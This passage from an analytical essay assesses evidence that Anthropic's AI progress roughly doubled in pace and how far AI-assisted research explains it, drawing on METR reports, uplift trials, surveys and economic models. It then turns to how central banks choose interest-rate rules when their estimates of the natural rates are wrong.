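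METR's finding on compute weakens Todd's suggestion of an unusually large training run, but dprkay was unsure whether the finding ruled out a single jump from more compute or only a lasting increase in compute growth. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace.

Catching up with other companies doesn't fully explain Anthropic's faster growth, because its models went on to take the lead, and Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest ECI record. If Anthropic had only been catching up, its growth should have slowed to the industry's rate once it drew level.

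The blogger nostalgebraist made a stronger version of the objection in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public ECI had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so the industry's frontier had not doubled in pace twice. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the effect of large-scale training for reasoning, which arrived a year later than at OpenAI.

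METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this, and Anthropic's lead does not refute it, because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up. The clearest test is whether Anthropic now improves at a new constant rate, as expected from a late start, or keeps accelerating, as expected from growth that feeds on itself. If AI tools are the cause, OpenAI should also speed up a second time as its own tools improve.

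The tests could also have distorted the estimates. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models' scores the least certain. *Over eight months of progress in two* raised the possibility that Anthropic trained its models with its internal benchmarks in mind, which would inflate its own index. The bend that nostalgebraist found in the public ECI makes it unlikely that Anthropic's private tests account for all of the apparent acceleration, but the public index also consists largely of tasks that are easy to check.

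### What changed the estimates

The table below lists the readings in order. The August figures concern how much AI was speeding up research, while the slope ratios measure the total speed-up from any cause, so the two are not strictly comparable.

| Date in 2026 | Months after October 2025 | Reading | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 6 | 1.86 to 4.3 times the old slope | Mythos Preview |
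| 16 April | 6 | Opus 4.7 close to the old trend | A second new model |
| Mid-August, public report | 10 | Speed-up from AI below 2 | A public summary of internal evidence |
| Mid-August, private report | 10 | Central estimate just below 2, possibly above | The internal figures |
| Late September | Nearly 12 | At least 1.5 | Opus 5.5 |
| Haiku system card | – | About 1.7 | More models |
| 5 November | 13 | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Recent unreleased models |

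Rescaling the data had less effect than the dispute suggested. Todd had heard that Anthropic fixed its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the earlier example, that mistake widens every gap on the index by the same proportion, so both slopes rise by that proportion and their ratio stays the same. The mistake would matter when comparing Anthropic with its rivals, since a score of 161 for Mythos Preview would fall to about 159.

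The choice of baseline matters more. Estimates of Anthropic's old slope include 13.6, 15.5 and 15.7 points a year, and Anterola and colleagues used 16.4. If the recent slope is 28.8, it is 2.1 times the lowest of these and 1.8 times the highest.

Among the new public models, Mythos Preview suggested a large acceleration, Opus 4.7 made Mythos look like an outlier, and the autumn releases again suggested one. Unreleased models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but they made a lasting change of pace more likely than a single jump.

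The November figure of 1.9 is nearly the same as the lowest ratio in the April system card, 1.86. But readers in April had no way to know whether 1.86 or 4.3 was the better estimate, or whether either pace would last.

### What outsiders can infer from a redacted report

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, since rivals could use a company's record of which methods worked. But it also means that companies are most likely to withhold the most informative evidence about acceleration.

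METR's overall judgement of "about twice" is very close to its published AECI estimate, so the unpublished evidence probably did not point strongly in another direction. Readers cannot tell how independent that evidence was, though, and several internal measures that all depend on similar tests would confirm the result much less than several separate ones.

The redactions are a bigger problem for the 80% figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that the public version omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report. A passage from the report quoted by dprkay mentions an Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation is redacted except for the fact that it is unrelated to AI. Outsiders therefore know that at least one rival explanation had support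 inside the company, but they cannot test it without knowing what it was.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Without the details of that finding, readers cannot judge whether METR looked for the right bottlenecks.

Outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR on these conclusions. Its disclosures and its refusal of payment are reasons to trust it. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism. METR did criticise the August report, which is some evidence that it did not hold back much.

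### How long recognition took

If the change began in October 2025, Anthropic published a measurement of it within about six months but treated it as a possible one-off. By August 2026, about ten months after the change began, the company's private central estimate was close to a doubling. Days before METR published, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

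Outside analysts also suspected an acceleration in April, but they had no strong evidence of a lasting one until METR's report, thirteen months after October 2025. About three of those months passed between Anthropic's private estimate and METR's publication. The other ten are consistent with the earlier calculation for a doubled slope, in which an analyst who must rule out a jump needs eight months on average and twelve to be fairly sure.

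Professional forecasters were surprised too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November was below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

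Thirteen months is much shorter than the four to six years economists needed to recognise changes in productivity growth. But Anthropic was moving at nearly twice the old pace, so in that time it made about as much progress as would previously have taken two years.

These delays are estimates. The October date depends on periods that METR chose with hindsight, and a gradual change would have no single starting date. If the factors unrelated to AI mattered most in late 2025, the AI-caused part of the speed-up began later, and analysts took less than thirteen months to recognise it. Future models could also lead METR to revise its estimate of 1.9, and its lowest alternative estimate implies very little acceleration.

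## Finding out whether AI is causing the speed-up

How long a speed-up lasts depends on its cause. If a company improves its models twice as fast because its compute is growing faster, progress will slow when that growth does. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI companies have been able to expand their compute faster than the world total because other organisations still hold most of the world's compute. Within a few years, the leading companies may hold so much that their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. If AI is doing the extra research, the better models that result can do still more research, and the pace may keep rising.

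METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Outsiders can still look for evidence against other possible causes and estimate whether AI helps researchers enough to explain the speed-up.

### Other causes and how to rule them out

| Possible cause | Observation that would rule it out | Evidence on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
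| Faster growth in training compute | Compute for training runs stayed on its old trend | METR is confident that this is not the explanation |
| Faster growth in research compute, used for experiments | Research compute grew at its old rate throughout | Disputed |
| More staff | The number of researchers grew no faster than before | METR studied staffing data; hiring alone is an unlikely explanation |
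| A new training method | The pace keeps rising after the method is in full use, even in work it does not affect | Open |
| Catching up with rivals | The pace holds after the company takes the lead | Anthropic took the lead, which weakens this explanation |

Hiring is unlikely to explain the speed-up, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much through hiring, however many people it hired.

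A new training method is harder to rule out as the cause. Epoch AI linked the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, and AI was doing little research at the time. Anthropic may have had the same kind of gain a year later.

These causes can overlap. AI may have helped develop the new method, or a company may buy more research compute because its AI agents can use it. AI's share of the speed-up then has no single value.

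### How much help a doubling would require

In November 2026, Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate to how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of training compute plus that of algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve by more than twice as much to double the total:

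overall pace = s × m + (1 − s)

Here s is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and m is how many times faster algorithms now improve. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, puts s at about two-thirds. Doubling the overall pace then requires an m of 2.5, or 3 if s is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which also allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

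The value of s is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that estimates of algorithmic progress could change by almost a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Much of the apparent progress may also have come from better data, or from a few algorithms that help mainly at large scale.

The next step is from algorithms to people. Researchers have to test their ideas, so progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas relationship, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a power, and the powers add up to 1. If labour and compute matter equally,

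m = L^0.5 × C^0.5

where L and C are labour and research compute relative to what they would otherwise have been. If C stays at 1, L has to be the square of m. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore require labour to be 4 to 9 times as productive.

The result depends heavily on the power to which labour is raised. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. When m is 2.5, a power of 0.7 requires labour to be 3.7 times as productive, 0.55 requires 5.3 times, and 0.3 requires 21 times.

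Cotra then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. At a faster pace, that difficulty rises faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the pace.

In the figures Cunningham and colleagues used, algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and r, the return to research, is 1. On those figures, after three months with m at 2.5, efficiency is 51% higher than it would have been at the old pace, and research effort has to be 51% higher to compensate. If compute stays on its old path, this takes 2.3 times as much labour, so the required uplift rises from about 6 to 14. After six months it is over 30. With r at 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the required uplift is about 10 after three months and 15 after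 six.

Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore reasonable if AI has driven the doubling for only a few months, but probably too low if AI has driven it for a year. The shorter period fits METR's view that factors unrelated to AI mattered more in late 2025.

An uplift of 10 is more extreme than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten working days for each day that passes outside. She notes that staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which is close to her estimate.

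### When compute and labour are poor substitutes

Cobb–Douglas assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. The opposite possibility is that beyond some point research cannot go any faster without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

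A more general formula covers both cases. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, which in the notation above is

m = [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute matters at the start, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. If γ and σ are both 0.5 and compute stays on its old path, the formula reduces to 2L/(1 + L), which stays below 2 however large L becomes.

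The table repeats Cotra's calculation with lower elasticities. The last three columns show the required labour uplifts, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Elasticity σ | Highest possible m | m = 2 | m = 2.5 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | No limit | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 14 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 5.8 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 40 | Impossible |
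| 0.5 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

At the bottom of Cotra's range, the amount of labour needed hardly changes until σ falls close to 0.5. At the top, it more than quadruples by the time σ falls to 0.67, and soon after that no amount is enough. If σ is as low as 0.5, AI labour alone cannot have doubled Anthropic's pace. In that case, either the measured speed-up is too high or something else contributed, most likely extra research compute.

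Interviews with AI researchers give some support for a low elasticity. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of those interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said experiments were already backlogged waiting for computers, so plentiful intellectual labour would not help enormously.

But if the elasticity were very low, research compute would have been a strict limit a few years ago, when companies had far less of it. Extra researchers would have been almost useless then, yet companies competed to hire them.

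### Research compute as a partial explanation

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

On Greenblatt's figures, if labour and research compute both rise to 2.5 times their old paths, m is 2.5 and the overall pace doubles. Without the extra compute, doubling the pace would take a labour uplift of 5.3. A labour uplift of 2.5 alone would give an m of 1.66 and an overall pace 1.44 times the old one. AI labour alone would thus account for 44% of the acceleration in the first case, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

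This argument rests largely on what Anthropic had reason to do, so the company's records of research compute would be the best test of it. The argument also allows for some compounding, because better AI makes extra compute more worthwhile. But the compute part of this feedback loop is limited by how fast the company can obtain chips or divert them from other uses.

### What the trials found

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly allow people to use AI on some tasks and not on others. In early 2025, METR did this with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models they used are long out of date, so the trial no longer shows how useful AI is, but it still shows that people can misjudge whether AI is speeding them up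 or slowing them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). But METR called the data an unreliable signal because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse.

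Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 80% on the other half. The true saving is 45%, but if the developer submits only the first half to the trial, the measured saving is 10%. This bias grows as AI improves, so successive trials of this kind could miss an acceleration entirely. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

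A newer design avoids the worst of this by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

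The pilot had only one task, so nobody could hold tasks back. But that task was speeding up code, which is the kind of easily checked work where AI is strongest. The pilot also measures the gain from one model to the next rather than the gain over using no AI. The gain is in human working time, and the research it supports may still have to wait for computers.

### What workers report

In May 2026, METR published a survey that asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. They estimated how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. They also answered questions about how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

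The answers differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours and spends 30 of them on her main project without AI. In the other ten, she uses AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken her 100 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 15 hours of work on the main project. The same week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so AI sped it up by a factor of 3.25. But that work is worth only 45 hours on the main project, so AI raised the value of her week by a factor of about 1.1.

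METR also found reasons to doubt the value estimates. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know that the believed and measured effects differed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied. For companies tracking their own research, METR recommends asking about value and prioritizing surveys of managers or productivity researchers over surveys of individual staff.

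Anthropic's early surveys were much smaller than its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The survey behind its February risk report covered 16 employees, according to METR. LessWrong user wunan quotes an earlier result for heavy users of AI, with a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In the March poll, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

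### Why Greenblatt and Kwa discount the self-reports

In April, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's guess that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making its employees work 1.55 times as fast. He thought that well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. His main objection was that nobody outside knew what the survey had asked. "Productivity uplift" can mean at least four things:

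- how much faster staff would have to work, without AI, to be equally productive (serial uplift)
- how many times more staff the company would need (parallel uplift)
- how much longer last week's work would have taken by hand
- the fraction of the work that AI does.

Cotra's calculation requires the first, and the others can give much higher figures for the same situation. A reply to Redwood Research called the last two nearly useless because both ignore how AI changes what work a company does. It called even the first imperfect, because faster humans would still write less code than humans with AI do, and would spend the time on other things.

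Greenblatt also thought a true uplift of 4 was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conclusions. By his formula, that uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the company's threshold of 2. Anthropic estimated that reaching the threshold would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of about 5.3 would be enough, and he put the AI Futures Project's figure at about 8. Either Anthropic had a very different model of research, or it did not take the survey literally.

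Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates AI's uplift from code output instead of opinions. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This estimate hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would move time away from coding. They would then have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the freed time would bring their overall uplift to 2.75. If coding is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 3, they would spend almost all their time on it, so they would need to code only 4.2 times as fast, for an uplift of 3.07. The estimate depends much more on the share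 of time researchers originally spent coding. The uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

Kwa settles on about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. He gives three further reasons why the truth could be lower:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing by the midpoint of about 1.8 brings the uplift down to roughly 2.
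- Researchers may be producing code that is barely worth having.
- They may spend more time coding than is useful, because working with AI is fun.

He thinks wordiness explains little of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI may also help with other research work. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

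Several modest corrections can together lower the estimate substantially. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains adds nothing, the eightfold increase shrinks to a useful increase of 2.7-fold, and the uplift is only 1.6. The second assumption has some support. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

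The table uses Greenblatt's formula to convert each estimate into an overall pace. It assumes research and training compute follow their previous trends, and it leaves out any slowdown from ideas getting harder to find. The dates matter because the models improved between estimates.

| Estimate | When in 2026 | Labour uplift | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers | February to April | 1.4 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
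| Anthropic's poll of research staff | March | 4 | 1.8 |
| Greenblatt's guess | April | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's estimate from code | Second quarter | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff | By November | 12 | 2.9 |

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November. By the same formula, that speed-up requires a labour uplift of about 3.7. So Greenblatt may have been right to discount the spring reports, even if uplift has since become large. The November reports look too high by this formula, but a 12-fold uplift could still be real if rising difficulty offset part of its effect.

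### More automation at the same pace

Even a large and growing uplift from AI might not speed up progress. If ideas get harder to find, research effort has to grow every year just to keep the pace constant, and AI may only be replacing growth that used to come from hiring.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and r is 1, as in the earlier figures, research effort also has to triple every year to sustain that pace. Compute for experiments may do so, since Kwa puts compute growth at about threefold a year. Labour then has to triple as well. If a company adds only 50% more researchers a year, AI has to double their productivity every year just to prevent a slowdown. Workers could therefore become four times as productive in two years without any acceleration. METR's survey respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and the rise between those two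 figures is less than a doubling.

This objection is a good reason not to infer acceleration from the share of code that AI writes or the number of tasks it automates. It is less persuasive when an index of progress has actually sped up. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI was the main reason, AI did more than offset the rising difficulty of research. But the same argument applies at the new pace, because AI could go on automating research while the company stays at twice its old speed.

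OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the kinds of data needed to tell whether AI is causing the speed-up: inputs, such as the use of AI agents relative to the cost of human labour, and outputs, such as the number of experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the use of agents grows rapidly while the index rises at a constant rate, automation is only maintaining the pace of progress.

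### What compounding would look like

The clearest sign would be an index whose slope keeps rising from one model to the next while staff, research compute and training compute grow no faster than before. A single change of slope would not be enough, since a new training method could also cause one.

The uplift from each extra point of capability should also be high enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15% more research productivity per ECI point when r is 1. Repeating METR's fixed-task trial with each new model would give a rough measure of the uplift. If two models were ten points apart, a 1.8-fold speed-up would be about 6% per point, well below the threshold. A company could get better evidence by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks early and comparing their progress with that of teams that have the same compute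 but not the new model.

Lifland and colleagues think that each ECI point has recently been adding more to research productivity than the last. We would expect this from compounding, but their conclusion rests partly on METR's view that AI caused the speed-up. If extra research compute caused more of the speed-up than METR thought, each point would have added less to productivity.

They also estimate how much compounding would change the forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Extending the recent pace in a straight line puts this in July or September 2027. Their fuller model, which includes further acceleration from automation, gives a median of February 2027 if AI is now speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The model gives a later date if the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, because it would then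 have grown more slowly than in most simulated runs that reach 1.7 by November.

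## Policy rules that worked despite wrong estimates

Governments and AI companies may have to respond to a speed-up before anyone knows what is causing it. Central banks have faced a similar problem for decades, so economists have looked for interest-rate rules that work acceptably even when estimates of the output gap and the natural rates are wrong. Nearly all the evidence on these rules comes from simulated economies, since the Federal Reserve has never committed to following one.

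### How a wrong estimate becomes a wrong interest rate

The Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, can be written with adjustable responses as

f = r̂ + π + θπ(π − π\*) + θu(u − û)

As before, f is the interest rate, π\* is the inflation target, and r̂ and û are the bank's estimates of the two natural rates. θπ and θu set how strongly the bank responds to inflation and unemployment. The original rule has θπ = 0.5 and θu = −1, and the stricter version has θu = −2.

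To find the policy error, we subtract the interest rate that the same rule would give with the true natural rates, r\* and u\*. Inflation and unemployment cancel, which leaves

policy error = (r̂ − r\*) + θu(u\* − û)

The second part grows in proportion to θu.

Orphanides and Williams, in the 2002 paper that measured how large such mistakes can be, studied a more general rule:

f(t) = θf·f(t−1) + (1 − θf)(r̂ + π) + θπ(π − π\*) + θu(u − û) + θΔu(u(t) − u(t−1))

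The first term ties the interest rate to its level in the previous quarter, and the last one responds to the change in unemployment. Misjudging the natural rates now causes an immediate error of

(1 − θf)(r̂ − r\*) + θu(u\* − û)

A θf close to 1 shrinks the first part but also carries old errors forward. With θf = 0.72 and θu = −1.83, a one-point mistake about unemployment initially moves the interest rate by 1.8 points. If the mistake lasted and the economy did not react, the interest rate error would grow to 6.5 points.

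Both parts vanish if θf is 1 and θu is 0. What remains is the difference rule:

f(t) = f(t−1) + θπ(π − π\*) + θΔu(u(t) − u(t−1))

The bank needs only last quarter's interest rate, inflation, and the change in unemployment. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, inflation is one point above target, and unemployment has just risen by 0.1 points. Orphanides and Williams found that θπ = 0.35 and θΔu = −5.96 worked best. With these values, inflation adds 0.35 points to the rate and unemployment subtracts 0.6, so the bank cuts the rate to about 3.75%.

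Money and Banking's *Living with uncertainty* explains the difference rule by subtracting yesterday's Taylor rule from today's, which cancels out natural rates that have barely moved. A literal subtraction, though, leaves the change in inflation, so a central bank following it would not react to inflation that stayed at 6% for years. The difference rule instead responds to inflation's distance from the target, so with steady unemployment the interest rate keeps rising until inflation is back on target.

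### A simulated economy with unknown natural rates

Orphanides and Williams estimated a small model of the US economy from quarterly data for 1969 to 2002. Rounded, its two main equations are

π(t) = 0.54·πᵉ(t+1) + 0.46·π(t−1) − 0.34·ũᵉ(t) + shock

ũ(t) = 0.26·ũᵉ(t+1) + 1.17·ũ(t−1) − 0.46·ũ(t−2) + 0.04·r̃(t−1) + shock

ũ is unemployment minus its natural rate, r̃ is the inflation-adjusted one-year interest rate minus its natural rate, and a superscript e marks what people expect. High interest rates slowly raise unemployment, which lowers inflation. People in the model have rational expectations, meaning that they know how the economy works and which rule the bank follows, and forecast accordingly. The natural rates drift at random, and the bank's errors about them fade by only 5 to 7% a quarter.

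The bank wants to keep this loss small:

L = 0.2·Var(π − π\*) + 0.8·Var(u − u\*) + 0.05·Var(Δf)

Var is the variance and Δf is the quarterly change in the interest rate. The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give inflation and output equal importance, because a one-point change in unemployment usually goes with a change of about two points in output. The last term modestly penalizes erratic interest rates.

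An index, s, measures how badly the bank misjudges the natural rates. At s = 0 it knows them exactly. At s = 1 it uses the right statistical method and makes errors as large as that method would have made in the past. At s = 2 the errors are twice as large, roughly what a bank might make with the wrong method. Orphanides and Williams included s = 3 to allow for imprecise estimates of the method's parameters.

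| Rule | θu | Loss at s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Taylor rule | −1.00 | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Taylor rule with the stronger response | −2.00 | 1.64 | 4.32 | 11.89 | 24.36 |
| Taylor rule, best values for s = 0 | −3.81 | 1.54 | 11.11 | 38.94 | 85.05 |
| Taylor rule, best values for s = 1 | −1.23 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 3.01 | 3.76 |
| General rule, best values for s = 0 | −1.83 | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
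| General rule, best values for s = 1 | −0.23 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

With perfect knowledge, the first three rules perform better the more strongly they respond to unemployment. At s = 1, they perform worse the more strongly they respond. Almost all the damage comes through inflation. Under the Taylor rule tuned for perfect knowledge, the standard deviation of inflation rises from 2 points at s = 0 to 20 at s = 3, while the standard deviation of the unemployment gap only doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2.

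Janet Yellen, a former Fed governor who later chaired the Fed, suggested in comments published with the paper that the main cause is the lasting inflation error described earlier. Under the original Taylor rule, a one-point mistake about unemployment leaves inflation two points off target. Under the rule tuned for perfect knowledge, the figure is 3.81/0.31, or about 12 points. (0.31 is that rule's response to inflation.)

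The difference rule's loss is the same for every value of s, because s affects only estimates that the rule does not use. More importantly, that loss is lower than the loss of every Taylor rule in the table, even when the estimates are perfect. When people know that the bank reverses its moves slowly, they expect a rise in interest rates to last, so long-term rates rise too. A small change in the bank's rate then has a large effect on spending.

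### The cost of overconfidence

A bank's loss rises far more when it underestimates its ignorance than when it overestimates it. If the bank uses the general rule designed for s = 0 when s is really 1, its loss is 4.71 instead of the 1.40 it would have with the right design, an increase of 3.31. If it makes the opposite mistake, its loss is 1.40 instead of 1.23, an increase of 0.17, or about a twentieth as much.

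Compared with the best rule for perfect knowledge, the difference rule does worse by 0.23 if the bank knows the natural rates and better by 3.25 if s is 1. If those are the only two possibilities, the difference rule is the better choice whenever the chance that s is 1 exceeds about 7%.

A bank that is unsure how large its errors are should also lean towards caution. Orphanides and Williams considered a bank that thinks all values of s, the size of its errors, from 0 to 2 are equally likely. The average is 1, but the bank's best rule is closer to the one for s = 2 because losses grow quickly as s rises.

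They also simulated something like the 1970s, in which both natural rates rose by 1.5 points over two and a half years and the bank was slow to notice. Under the original Taylor rule, inflation peaked 3 points above target. Under the general rule designed for perfect knowledge, it peaked nearly 7 points above and was still almost 3 points too high after seven years. The difference rule could not prevent the initial rise either, but inflation returned to target much sooner.

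Adding up the difference rule over many quarters shows why the damage is limited:

total change in f = θπ × (sum of all inflation gaps) + θΔu × (total change in u)

When the economy settles at its new natural rates, the interest rate and unemployment are both 1.5 points higher. The quarterly inflation gaps must therefore sum to (1.5 + 5.96 × 1.5)/0.35, or about 30. That is the same total as if inflation stayed three points above target for two and a half years and then returned to it. With the Taylor rule, the excess inflation lasts as long as the bank's mistake.

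If the natural rates do not change, the gaps sum to zero, so the bank has to follow a period of high inflation with one of low inflation. This is close to targeting the price level, a connection Williams discussed in an FRBSF Economic Letter (2017).

### When to respond less, and when to respond more

The economist William Brainard gave the classic argument for caution in 1967. His policymaker knows the problem but not how well the remedy works. Suppose the bank wants to remove a deviation x, and an action of size c removes b·c of it, where b averages 1 but is uncertain. To minimise the expected squared miss, the bank should choose

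c = x/(1 + s_b²)

where s_b is the standard deviation of b. If x is 2 and b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the best action is 1.6. The possible misses are then 1.2 and −0.4, with an average square of 0.8. A full response of 2 would miss by 1 in one direction or the other, with an average square of 1.

Orphanides and Williams give a related example in which the bank doubts its information instead of its tools. It wants to match c to x but sees only a noisy reading, z = ξx + η. If it knows that ξ is 1 and knows how noisy the reading is, its best action is

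c = κz, where κ = σx²/(σx² + ση²)

σx² and ση² are the variances of x and of the noise. If they are equal, κ is 0.5, and a reading of 2 calls for an action of 1. But 1 is also the bank's best estimate of x, so it acts exactly as it would if it knew that x was 1. Economists call this certainty equivalence. The estimate already allows for the noise, and there is no reason for further caution.

That changes if the bank does not know how reliable its readings are. Suppose ξ may be above or below 1 by sξ, and the standard deviation of the noise may be above or below its average, ση, by sη. The best response to z becomes

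θ = σx²/[(1 + sξ²)σx² + ση² + sη²]

If σx and ση are both 1 and both spreads are 0.5, then θ is 0.4, so the bank should respond to a reading of 2 with an action of only 0.8.

Certainty equivalence holds only if the economy is linear, the loss is quadratic, the central bank knows the right model, and its rule can use every relevant variable. The last two conditions fail because central banks do not know the right model of the natural rates and a simple rule uses only a few variables. In the simulations, the best response to the unemployment gap in a Taylor rule therefore shrank from −3.81 at s = 0 to −1.23 at s = 1, and approached zero beyond s = 2.

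But when one measurement is uncertain, the bank should rely more on the others. Over the same range, from s = 0 to s = 1, the best response to inflation rose from 0.31 to 1.37. In the general rule, the best response to the change in unemployment more than doubled, from −2.39 to −5.39.

Some kinds of uncertainty call for a stronger response even to the problem itself. Money and Banking gives the example of a bank that does not know how long a shock will last. To see how this works, suppose a deviation is multiplied by *a* each quarter if the bank does nothing, and the bank can subtract a share *k* of its current size. The bank tries to minimize the sum of all squared deviations and squared actions.

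If a is known to be 0.9, the best k is 0.54. If a is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.2, its average is still 0.9, but the best k rises to about 0.65. A deviation that grows by a fifth every quarter does much more harm than one that fades quickly, so the bank should give that possibility more weight. Under robust control, the bank goes further and chooses the action whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. Here that means a k of 0.79, the best response if a is 1.2.

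In Brainard's case the bank can do harm by acting too strongly, whereas the main danger here is that a problem compounds while the bank holds back. Advice to "be cautious under uncertainty" therefore means little unless the adviser specifies which quantity is uncertain.

### Rules that survive a change of model

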